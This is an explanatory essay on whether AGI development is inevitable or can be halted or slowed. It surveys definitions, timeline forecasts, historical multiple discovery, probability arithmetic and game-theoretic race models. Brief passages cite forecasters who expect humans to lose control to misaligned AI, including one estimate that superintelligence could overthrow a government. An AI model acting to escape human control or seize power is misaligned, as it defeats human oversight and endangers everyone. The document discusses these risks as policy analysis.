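# Whether AGI Development Can Be Stopped or Only Absorbed, and Whether Arguing About It Distracts From Nearer-Term Problems

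## What the debate is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work skilled humans can do. Several large technology companies are trying to build it, and people disagree about how everyone else should respond. Some think that if AGI is possible, somebody will build it, so society can only adapt. Others think governments or the companies themselves could and should stop or slow the work. A third group objects that this dispute distracts from harms that AI already causes and that people could reduce now, such as fraud, abusive imagery and biased decisions.

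The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, and some researchers replied that the letter overlooked the harms AI was already causing.

### Terms, and a disputed threshold

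Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, which is a step beyond AGI. Much of the fear in this debate is about superintelligence, because people might be unable to control something so much more capable than they are.

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. Much of what worries people is the loss of control. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast discussion that Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, humans will probably lose control to AI systems whose aims differ from the ones their makers intended. He said he did not expect everyone to be dead in a couple of years.

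Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chips. It matters to this debate because large amounts of it require data centres, electricity and specialised hardware, which outsiders can see and count more easily than ideas.

AGI is the hardest of these terms to define. When OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected the objections. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University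 of Sydney objected to the definitions. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Johnson pointed out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI's other definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", does not specify which humans or what the systems must be smarter at.

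*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) observed that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists, and a model's score on an existing one can depend heavily on the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said it was not calling Astra AGI on the basis of either score. It is also unclear which system should be judged. Within days of these statements, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A different and stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised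 and checked it. A company might have most of the abilities people associate with AGI spread across several systems.

One solution is to define the threshold by measurement. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people, grouped by a standard theory of human cognitive abilities, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both models are now old, but GPT-5's uneven results are still instructive. It got full marks in some areas and zero in another, so someone who cares about the average and someone who cares about the gaps could draw opposite conclusions.

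AGI is hard to define partly because "general" and "human-level" describe different things. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, written two weeks after Astra's release, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who emphasizes generality, believes AGI arrived with those language models. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks today's models don't qualify because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less material.

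More evidence may never settle what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) places AGI among what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, words like "art" or "democracy" that both describe and praise a thing, so that competent speakers keep disagreeing even after they agree on the facts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the term's vagueness helps technology companies avoid accountability while they collect private investment and public money.

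The disagreement over what counts as AGI has practical consequences. A law or treaty that bans AGI has to ban something an inspector can recognise, and a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

### Three questions that people run together

The debate involves three questions: whether anyone can stop the development of AGI, whether anyone should, and whether arguing about this is a good use of attention. Speakers often switch from one to another, as when someone answers a plea to stop by saying that stopping will never happen. The answer to the first question depends on what governments and companies are able to do and on what "stop" means. Preventing AGI everywhere and forever is much harder than holding development below some level for ten years. The second depends on what AGI would bring and what would be lost by stopping it. The third depends on what else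 the same time and political effort could achieve.

A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. The journalist Garrison Lovely, writing in Obsolete, holds that AGI is not inevitable and doubts that anyone should build a technology that may kill everyone. A libertarian might agree that a ban could work but reject it as worse than allowing development. An engineer might expect AGI to cause a catastrophe but see no way to prevent it.

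The third question is also independent of the first two. A diplomat who believes that a halt is both possible and desirable could still think public argument about it is useless because only a private agreement between Washington and Beijing would achieve it. A mayor who thinks AGI is unstoppable and, on balance, welcome could value the argument as a way to warn voters of what is coming.

### Four responses

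The first response is a halt, an enforced stop to developing AI above some level of capability, for either a fixed or an open-ended period. In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on training frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026). On the same panel, the entrepreneur Max Hodak said a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

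Pacing is a milder approach in which developers slow capability gains, without ending them, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed the idea, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026).

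Absorption means letting the technology arrive and changing institutions, defences and habits so that society can bear its effects. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates comes close to this position. In an October 2026 interview logged by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), he advised people to prepare for 20 years of "tumultuous" disruption, though this advice does not rule out also slowing development.

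People who prioritize present harms want attention and resources to go to damage that AI systems already cause or are about to cause. Hanna and Bender hold this view, and they regard the claim that AGI is inevitable as part of the sales pitch.

These positions overlap. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback who recently joined OpenAI's board, wants laboratories to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His proposal is either a conditional halt or a strict form of pacing. The four responses also address different questions. Halt and pacing concern whether anyone should stop or slow AGI, while absorption usually rests on the belief that nobody can. Putting present harms first is mainly a view about what deserves attention, and a person can combine it with any of the other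 three.

### How near AGI may be

As of December 2026, forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to the second half of the century. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is among the earliest. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. It forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. This means, roughly, that a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

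Their biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. They then extended recent trends by several methods and got arrival dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their argument depends heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

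Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In the discussion Patel hosted on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, put it above 50%. They differ chiefly over the possibility of a software-only singularity. The idea is that better AI systems could use a fixed stock of compute and data more efficiently to do AI research, which would yield still better systems, and that this loop could run long enough to compress about ten years of progress into six months. Erdil does not think the evidence supports much confidence in that.

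The latest dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a large panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defines AGI unusually precisely, as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, said 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians of 80% and 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by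 2039, though this is only a rough procedure.

These forecasters differ partly because they define AGI differently, but mostly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Automating research inside one company is a narrower achievement than matching strong professionals in every desk job at a tolerable price, so the first could well come years before the second. But the AI Futures group also sees a substantial chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028, which would take more skill than the panel's definition requires.

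There is reason to discount the panel's late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a small example from the panel's own survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

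Other informed people now mostly give early dates. Hassabis says two to three years, and Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. People who expected fast progress have done well recently, but that does not make them reliable. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looked especially trustworthy.

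### Why the date matters

The inevitability argument holds that if AGI is possible, someone will build it and efforts to prevent it must fail. A short timeline supports this argument in one respect, because treaties, inspections and new laws take years, and there may not be enough time for them if AGI is due in 2027. But a short timeline also means that AGI would be built by the few companies and countries now at the front, and a few parties are easier to bind than many. If AGI is due in 2050, governments have decades to prepare controls, but more developers also have decades to catch up, and computing may become far cheaper. An early date therefore makes a halt more urgent and leaves less time to arrange one, but it doesn't show that a halt is impossible. The AI Futures forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so citing it as proof that a slowdown would fail is circular.

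The timing of AGI bears more directly on the distraction argument, which claims that attention to AGI or extinction reduces the attention or resources given to present harms. If AGI is 25 years off, a legislator who spends this session on it instead of on fraud or biased hiring software is putting a distant problem ahead of an urgent one, and needs a reason, such as that the preparations will take decades. If AGI is one or two years off, it is itself a near-term problem, and critics would have to argue instead that the forecasts are wrong or that talking about AGI does nothing to make it safer.

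There is some evidence that differing timelines drive the disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Disagreements about jobs were broadly similar, but values and definitions played a larger part in arguments about AI companions and human relationships. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, and the arguments people make in public may not be the ones that convinced them. If the pattern holds more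 widely, better evidence about timing could change opinion on extinction risk considerably but leave some disputes over present harms unchanged.

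## The argument that AGI is inevitable

Spelled out in full, the inevitability argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AGI is possible.
2. The means of building it will spread to many actors, such as companies, governments and research groups.
3. At least one of those actors will want AGI enough to build it.
4. Nobody can stop all of them.
5. So someone will build AGI.

Strictly, the argument needs only one developer that is able, willing and impossible to stop. But the second premise makes the next two easier to believe, because with more developers it is more likely that one of them is reckless or desperate, and harder to police them all. None of the premises includes a date, so someone could accept all four and not expect AGI until 2150.

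### Strong statements of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea a careful form in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), calling it the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom reasons that a neglected technology gets easier to build as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough or somebody reaches the same capability by another route. On this view, funding decisions affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it does.

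Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would achieve it. Or people might never develop something they could have developed, even while the rest of science continues. He also offers a weaker version, in which humanity obtains most of these capabilities, and he notes that having a capability does not mean anyone will use it. If the conjecture is true, a ban on AGI alone would eventually fail as long as other research continued, but it could still last fifty years before failing.

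In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei called the idea of stopping powerful AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can work on its own for days or weeks, which is a higher bar than AGI. He argued that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right mix of data and computation, and that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". If one company declines to build it, he wrote, others will do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology is so valuable and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a stop.

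He then allowed for "a slight moderation", in which democracies could deny autocracies the chips and chipmaking equipment they need and use the resulting lead of a few years to build more carefully. By September he was asking for a coordinated slowdown, which is at least in tension with what he wrote in January.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make the most sweeping version of the argument. *The future of AI is already written* argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". It compares civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where the water reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, so someone can believe automation is inevitable without expecting it soon.

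### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Calling AGI inevitable can mean that it will arrive eventually, within some number of years, or no matter what anyone does. These claims need different evidence, and people who argue for one often end up asserting another.

Fernando Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026) describes the most common mistake in arguing that AGI is inevitable. The essay is about superintelligence, but the point applies equally to AGI. Borretti observes that "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, and over that span almost anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable in this sense, if only because of thermodynamics. The mistake is to go from "machines will probably surpass us within a million years" to "so we might as well build them today". Borretti compares this to a man who reasons that since he will die someday, he might as well die now. He suggests saying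 "n-inevitable" instead, where n is a number of years, so that other people can check a claim such as "AGI is 5-inevitable".

Even a correct forecast of that kind would not show that AGI will come whatever anyone does. Trains will almost certainly run in London next Tuesday, but only because thousands of people will decide to go to work. Borretti contrasts this with the sunrise, which no decision affects. A forecast of AGI by 2030 is usually a forecast of what people will choose, and it would be wrong if they chose differently.

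Amodei's essay uses all three meanings within a few sentences. The remark about the transistor concerns what happens eventually, "nearly as fast" concerns the next few years, and "untenable" concerns what anyone could do. The evidence is weaker for each successive claim. The simplicity of the recipe is a good reason to expect that somebody will use it one day, but a weak reason to think that governments could not delay it for twenty years. Barnett and colleagues also retreat from their own strongest wording when they grant that bans can "only delay the inevitable". A long delay would achieve most of what a ban is meant to do for someone who wants thirty years to make AI safe.

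### Technological determinism and multiple discovery

People use "technological determinism" for two ideas. One is that technology largely determines what a society is like. Keller accepts this in *Water Above the Ocean*, arguing that much of a society's nature can be predicted from its mode of production. The other is that technology itself follows a fixed path, so that people invent much the same things in much the same order regardless of what they prefer. A person can accept the first idea and reject the second, and only the second supports the claim that AGI is inevitable.

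The main evidence that technology follows a fixed path is that different people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On the same day in 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues add that whole societies converge. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

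In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, according to the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*. On this view, a discovery that only one person made is the exception that needs explaining.

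These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had taken up another trade, someone else would have invented the telephone, probably within months. The same reasoning supports part of what Amodei wrote, because if one AI company closed, its rivals would soon make the same advances. But almost none of the cases on these lists tests the effect of a rule that binds every inventor.

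The lists of multiple discoveries also can't show how common such discoveries are, because they don't count the inventions that had only one inventor or the possible inventions that nobody made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* explains why even a modern database of twin discoveries in science can't supply the rate. Its algorithm looks for pairs of papers that other papers cite together, and it can only find a pair if each paper has at least five citations, so it leaves out an unknown share of the literature.

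A few inventions are known that people could have made but didn't, though these are the hardest to count. In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago notes that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys and built long paved roads, yet never made a cart. The ancient Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens, and nobody made machines of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century. A determinist can answer that Mexico City has plenty of wheels today. Drago objects that this makes determinism impossible to refute, because a determinist can always say that a missing technology is just late.

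Barnett and colleagues can fall back on a narrower claim, that nobody can prevent a technology that gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage. Drago thinks this is no easier to refute, since a determinist can always decide afterwards that any technology people gave up had offered no decisive advantage. He is right about the broad theory, but the narrow claim can be tested, provided its defenders specify in advance which technologies count.

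In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton hypothesized that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. A law or treaty could hardly undo the accumulation of knowledge and tools for AGI, but it might well leave too few investigators working on it.

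Cost makes the second condition even more important. Hall and Héroult could each attempt their process without a government's help. Borretti estimates that even a slight advance at the frontier of AI now takes hundreds of billions of dollars, so a lone inventor is unlikely to repeat the work by accident. A project on that scale goes ahead because boards, investors and governments approve it. The AI companies are also less independent of one another than Hall and Héroult were. Borretti points out that the same researchers move between them, and that they all took up the same methods in the same years. When several laboratories reach a result at about the same time, they may have copied one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a fixed path.

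Barnett and colleagues also take an example from AI itself. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Drago replies that people's choices had brought that moment forward. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable, and wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return. In his view, these choices brought general intelligence decades closer. That figure is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, people have already sped up the arrival of AGI considerably, which makes it harder to insist that they couldn't delay it.

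### How the odds add up

Much of the argument's appeal comes from arithmetic. Even if each developer is unlikely to succeed in a given year, with enough developers and enough years one surely will. Suppose that N developers each have an independent chance p of building AGI in any one year. The chance that all of them fail for T years is (1 − p)^(N × T), so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^(N × T). The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves over 20 years.

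| Developers | Yearly chance for each | Chance that someone builds AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 5% | about 87% |
| 10 | 0.5% | about 63% |
| 2 | 0.5% | about 18% |

With ten developers, each with a 5% yearly chance of building AGI, AGI looks inevitable. With two it is still very likely, but if those two make an agreement that cuts each one's yearly chance to 0.5%, it probably doesn't happen within the 20 years. The same tenfold cut achieves much less with ten developers, so it matters a lot whether the means of building AGI spread. The calculation shows how much such an agreement would lower the chance of AGI, but not whether anyone could reach or enforce one.

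The result also depends heavily on whether the developers' chances of success are independent. If all ten are waiting for the same missing idea or relying on the same supply of chips, so that in any year they succeed or fail together, they count as one developer, and the chance over 20 years drops from over 99.9% to about 64%. Similarly, if there is a 30% chance that present methods can't produce AGI at all, the combined chance of the companies using those methods stays below 70%, however many there are. Dependence can also raise the chance, as when a stolen design or a published paper suddenly improves everyone's odds.

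The third assumption is that the odds stay fixed, and they almost certainly won't. If the agreement between the two developers collapses after ten years and each one's yearly chance returns to 5%, the 20-year figure climbs from 18% to about 68%. If the agreement lasts but never gets stricter, the figure reaches about 63% after a century and keeps rising. The argument can say "eventually" because a constant yearly chance, however small, adds up to near certainty over a long enough period.

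A yearly chance of AGI that shrinks fast enough never adds up to certainty. If the combined chance across all developers starts at 1% a year and halves every decade as inspectors get better at their work, the chance that anyone ever builds AGI is only about 14%. Cheaper computing would have the opposite effect. If two developers, each with a 5% chance per year, became ten after the first decade, the 20-year chance would be 99.8%. So whether AGI is inevitable even in the long run depends on whether controls improve faster than AGI gets easier to build, which can't be determined from the formula.

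### Testing the premises

The premise that AGI is possible used to attract the most criticism, but it is now the safest of the four. Erik Larson, whose book on the "myth" of AI was discussed in the Taipei Times (2024), argued that hopes of human-level AI rest on a mistaken belief that human intelligence is only calculation and problem-solving. He may be right about the human mind, but most people now define AGI by the work a system can do, and a machine could do that work without thinking as people do. Borretti adds that evolution produced the brain without being able to plan ahead or easily undo its mistakes, so engineers should expect to do better. Events since 2024 have also weakened Larson's case. Amodei recalled that AI had struggled with primary-school sums three years before his essay, and by September 2026 an OpenAI model had proved a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations.

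The premise that the means will spread is much weaker, and Garrison Lovely bases his case on that weakness. In an article excerpted in Obsolete, he quotes Sam Altman's 2019 remark that "Technology happens because it is possible" and answers that technology comes from deliberate human choices. He thinks very few people are making those choices for AGI. *Help me launch Obsolete* (Lovely, 2026) describes a tiny group backed by the richest organisations in the world.

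Borretti counts only two frontier companies, both in the same city. That count is too low, since Lovely includes Google and Borretti accepts that China is in the race, but a fuller list would still be short. Skilled people are also scarce. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add another half billion.

Defenders of the premise reply that this concentration is temporary. If the recipe is as simple as Amodei thinks, then money is the main barrier, and that barrier falls as computing gets cheaper. Oblinger, in an essay on why nobody can stop AGI, suspects that closing the remaining gap may not involve anything easy to monitor, such as huge training runs or warehouses of chips. If so, outsiders could catch up sooner than present costs imply. The scale of the resources going into AGI is the reason so few can attempt it, but Lovely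 concedes that this unprecedented scale is also the best reason to believe the project will succeed.

If AGI arrives while only today's leading developers can build it, the argument no longer relies on the second premise and becomes a claim that nobody can restrain a handful of companies and two governments. That may be true, but it is a political claim, and the history of the telephone is little help in judging it.

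The third premise, that somebody will want AGI enough, looks strong because the rewards are so large, but people may want cures and profits without wanting AGI. Drago hopes that companies will build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, and that workers will pay well for tools that keep them employed. Barnett and colleagues answer that a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Wherever that holds, the system that needs no human will outcompete the one that does. Their example shows why a buyer would prefer full automation if it were on sale, but it doesn't show that governments must allow the sale.

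Borretti makes a different objection, that nobody should want benefits they won't live to enjoy. He argues that if humans lose control of superintelligent machines, the enormous economy those machines build will not be for us. Developers who believed this would lose their motive to build AGI. But Oblinger points out that many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 1%, or even above 10%, and still favour going ahead for the sake of the benefits. The third premise therefore holds, though it depends on what developers believe about the danger, which could change.

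Most of the disagreement is about whether anyone can stop all the firms and states developing AGI. Oblinger compares them to a person holding their breath. They seem to have complete control over what they do, but only until restraint means losing profit or power. As evidence he cites climate change, where most scientists agree that the danger is real, but decades of effort have slowed emissions without ending them. He concludes that humanity applies extreme pressure only when it is nearly certain of disaster, and that a mere risk from AGI will not be enough.

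The comparison with emissions supports less than he takes from it. Very few people train frontier AI, whereas almost everyone on Earth burns fossil fuels, directly or indirectly. And if AI development were slowed but not stopped, as with emissions, people who want more time for safety work would count that as a partial success. Lovely's own research persuaded him that stopping is "ambitious, but eminently achievable". One of his main reasons is that the Nuclear Freeze movement helped to turn Ronald Reagan towards arms control. That is evidence that public pressure can change a leader's mind, though limiting existing weapons is a different task from preventing an invention. Whether the fourth premise holds will depend on practical matters such as who controls the chip supply and how strongly rivals distrust each other.

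### Whether the belief makes itself true

Several critics think the inevitability argument helps bring about what it predicts. In McKenzie's *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* (2026), a podcast interview, Lovely said that almost nobody wants machines to make humanity obsolete, and that people let the project continue partly because they don't think they can stop it. Borretti describes how believing in inevitability affects those closest to the technology. An executive who is sure that superintelligence is coming decides it is best to build it first. A national security official sees a race to win. A safety researcher looks for ways to make superintelligence go well and never seriously considers preventing it.

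The belief can also affect the public. In an essay quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, wrote that when we accept AGI as inevitable we "stop asking whether it should be built". Amodei's essay similarly calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", but he doesn't consider whether his own claim about the technology's creation might also be self-fulfilling.

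Drago also mocks Mechanize for hiring engineers to bring about a future it calls unavoidable, comparing this to Marx writing pamphlets to urge on a revolution he thought history had guaranteed. Drago argues that people who truly believed in inevitability would have no need to recruit. This isn't quite fair to Barnett and colleagues, who say openly that the choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. A person can consistently think an event is certain and still work to make it happen sooner.

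None of these critics has measured how much the belief matters, and the money would still attract developers who had never thought about inevitability. A self-fulfilling belief can also be true. If every developer goes ahead because it expects the others to, those expectations will turn out to be correct. But AGI would then have depended on those expectations, so it would not have been inevitable. It is difficult for one developer to change them alone. The head of a laboratory who would gladly stop if the others did gains little by privately giving up the belief, and would need some reason to think that competitors had given it up too.

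## Competition between developers, and the excuse that someone else will do it

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can describe quite precisely the problem facing a laboratory head who would stop developing AGI only if the others stopped. Whether rivals have to race depends mostly on what one of them would gain by racing alone.

### Two versions of the race

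Suppose two developers each decide whether to race towards AGI or hold back. The table gives the payoffs to one of them. The numbers are invented and indicate only how good or bad each outcome is for that developer.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if winning alone is a prize | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if an unsafe win also harms the winner | 2 | 1 |

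If a developer gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 when both hold back, 1 when both race and 0 for holding back alone, then racing is better whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back don't help, since each developer gains by breaking its own. The outcome changes only if somebody changes the incentives, for example by punishing whoever races.

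If racing alone has a payoff of 2, a developer's best choice depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. Let q be that probability. Holding back then yields 3 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q on average, and racing yields 2 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + q. Holding back is better when 3q is greater than 1 + q, so q must be above one half. A developer who thinks the rival is 60% likely to hold back should also hold back (1.8 against 1.6). At 40%, the developer should race (1.2 against 1.4), even though both sides would prefer that neither did. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

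People who say a rival will always go ahead usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In a stag hunt, by contrast, the rival goes ahead only out of mistrust, so reassurance or a way to check what the other side is doing may be enough to prevent the race.

### How dangerous winning has to be

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a safety treaty seemed "fanciful", because each side would be too tempted to break it and reach superintelligence first. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that mutual restraint can't work unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both and answers with a short calculation.

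Let W be the value of winning the race with a superintelligence that stays under control, D the size of the loss if the winner loses control of it, and p the chance of that happening. If nobody builds superintelligence, the payoff is 0. Racing against a rival who holds back is worth (1 − p) × W − p × D, which is negative when p exceeds W / (W + D). If D equals W, this threshold is 50%, which is Ash's figure. If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt. The formula leaves out the harm from losing to the rival because a developer whose rival holds back can't lose the race.

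Even when a race is a stag hunt, in which each developer does best to hold back if the other does, it can be very hard to stop. The fear of losing raises the amount of trust a developer needs before it should hold back. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, its chance is 20%, and each side is equally likely to win if both race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a developer should hold back once it is about 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be about 62% confident. When the chance of catastrophe is only slightly above 10%, it needs to be almost certain.

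Readers of the essay suggested, conversely, that winning might be worth far more than the essay assumes. A winner might control vast resources for an extremely long time. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might believe that a pause would mean dying before the cure arrives. Both considerations raise W and push the game back towards a prisoner's dilemma.

The evidence about how developers see their own payoffs comes mostly from their statements. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has called it "not zero" and Demis Hassabis "probably non-negligible". By Amodei's and Musk's figures, the race is a stag hunt for anyone who thinks catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,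 2026) describes company heads' calls for a slowdown. These calls are weaker evidence than they look, because in both games each player would rather that everyone held back than that everyone raced. The games differ in what a developer does when it is sure the others will hold back, and no AI company has yet been in that position.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that much later work starts from. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

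Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the team's enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would win one time in n anyway, and in those cases the lower safety reduces its expected payoff by ε. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ / (e × n). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams therefore mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so loses less, on average, by lowering its safety.

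The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when enmity is at its maximum and μ is 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

The surprising result is that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A leading team that knows a rival is just behind will cut its precautions to stay in front, and it will cut them further when the gap is smaller. A team that knows only its own capability won't take risks unless it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only when every team is weak.

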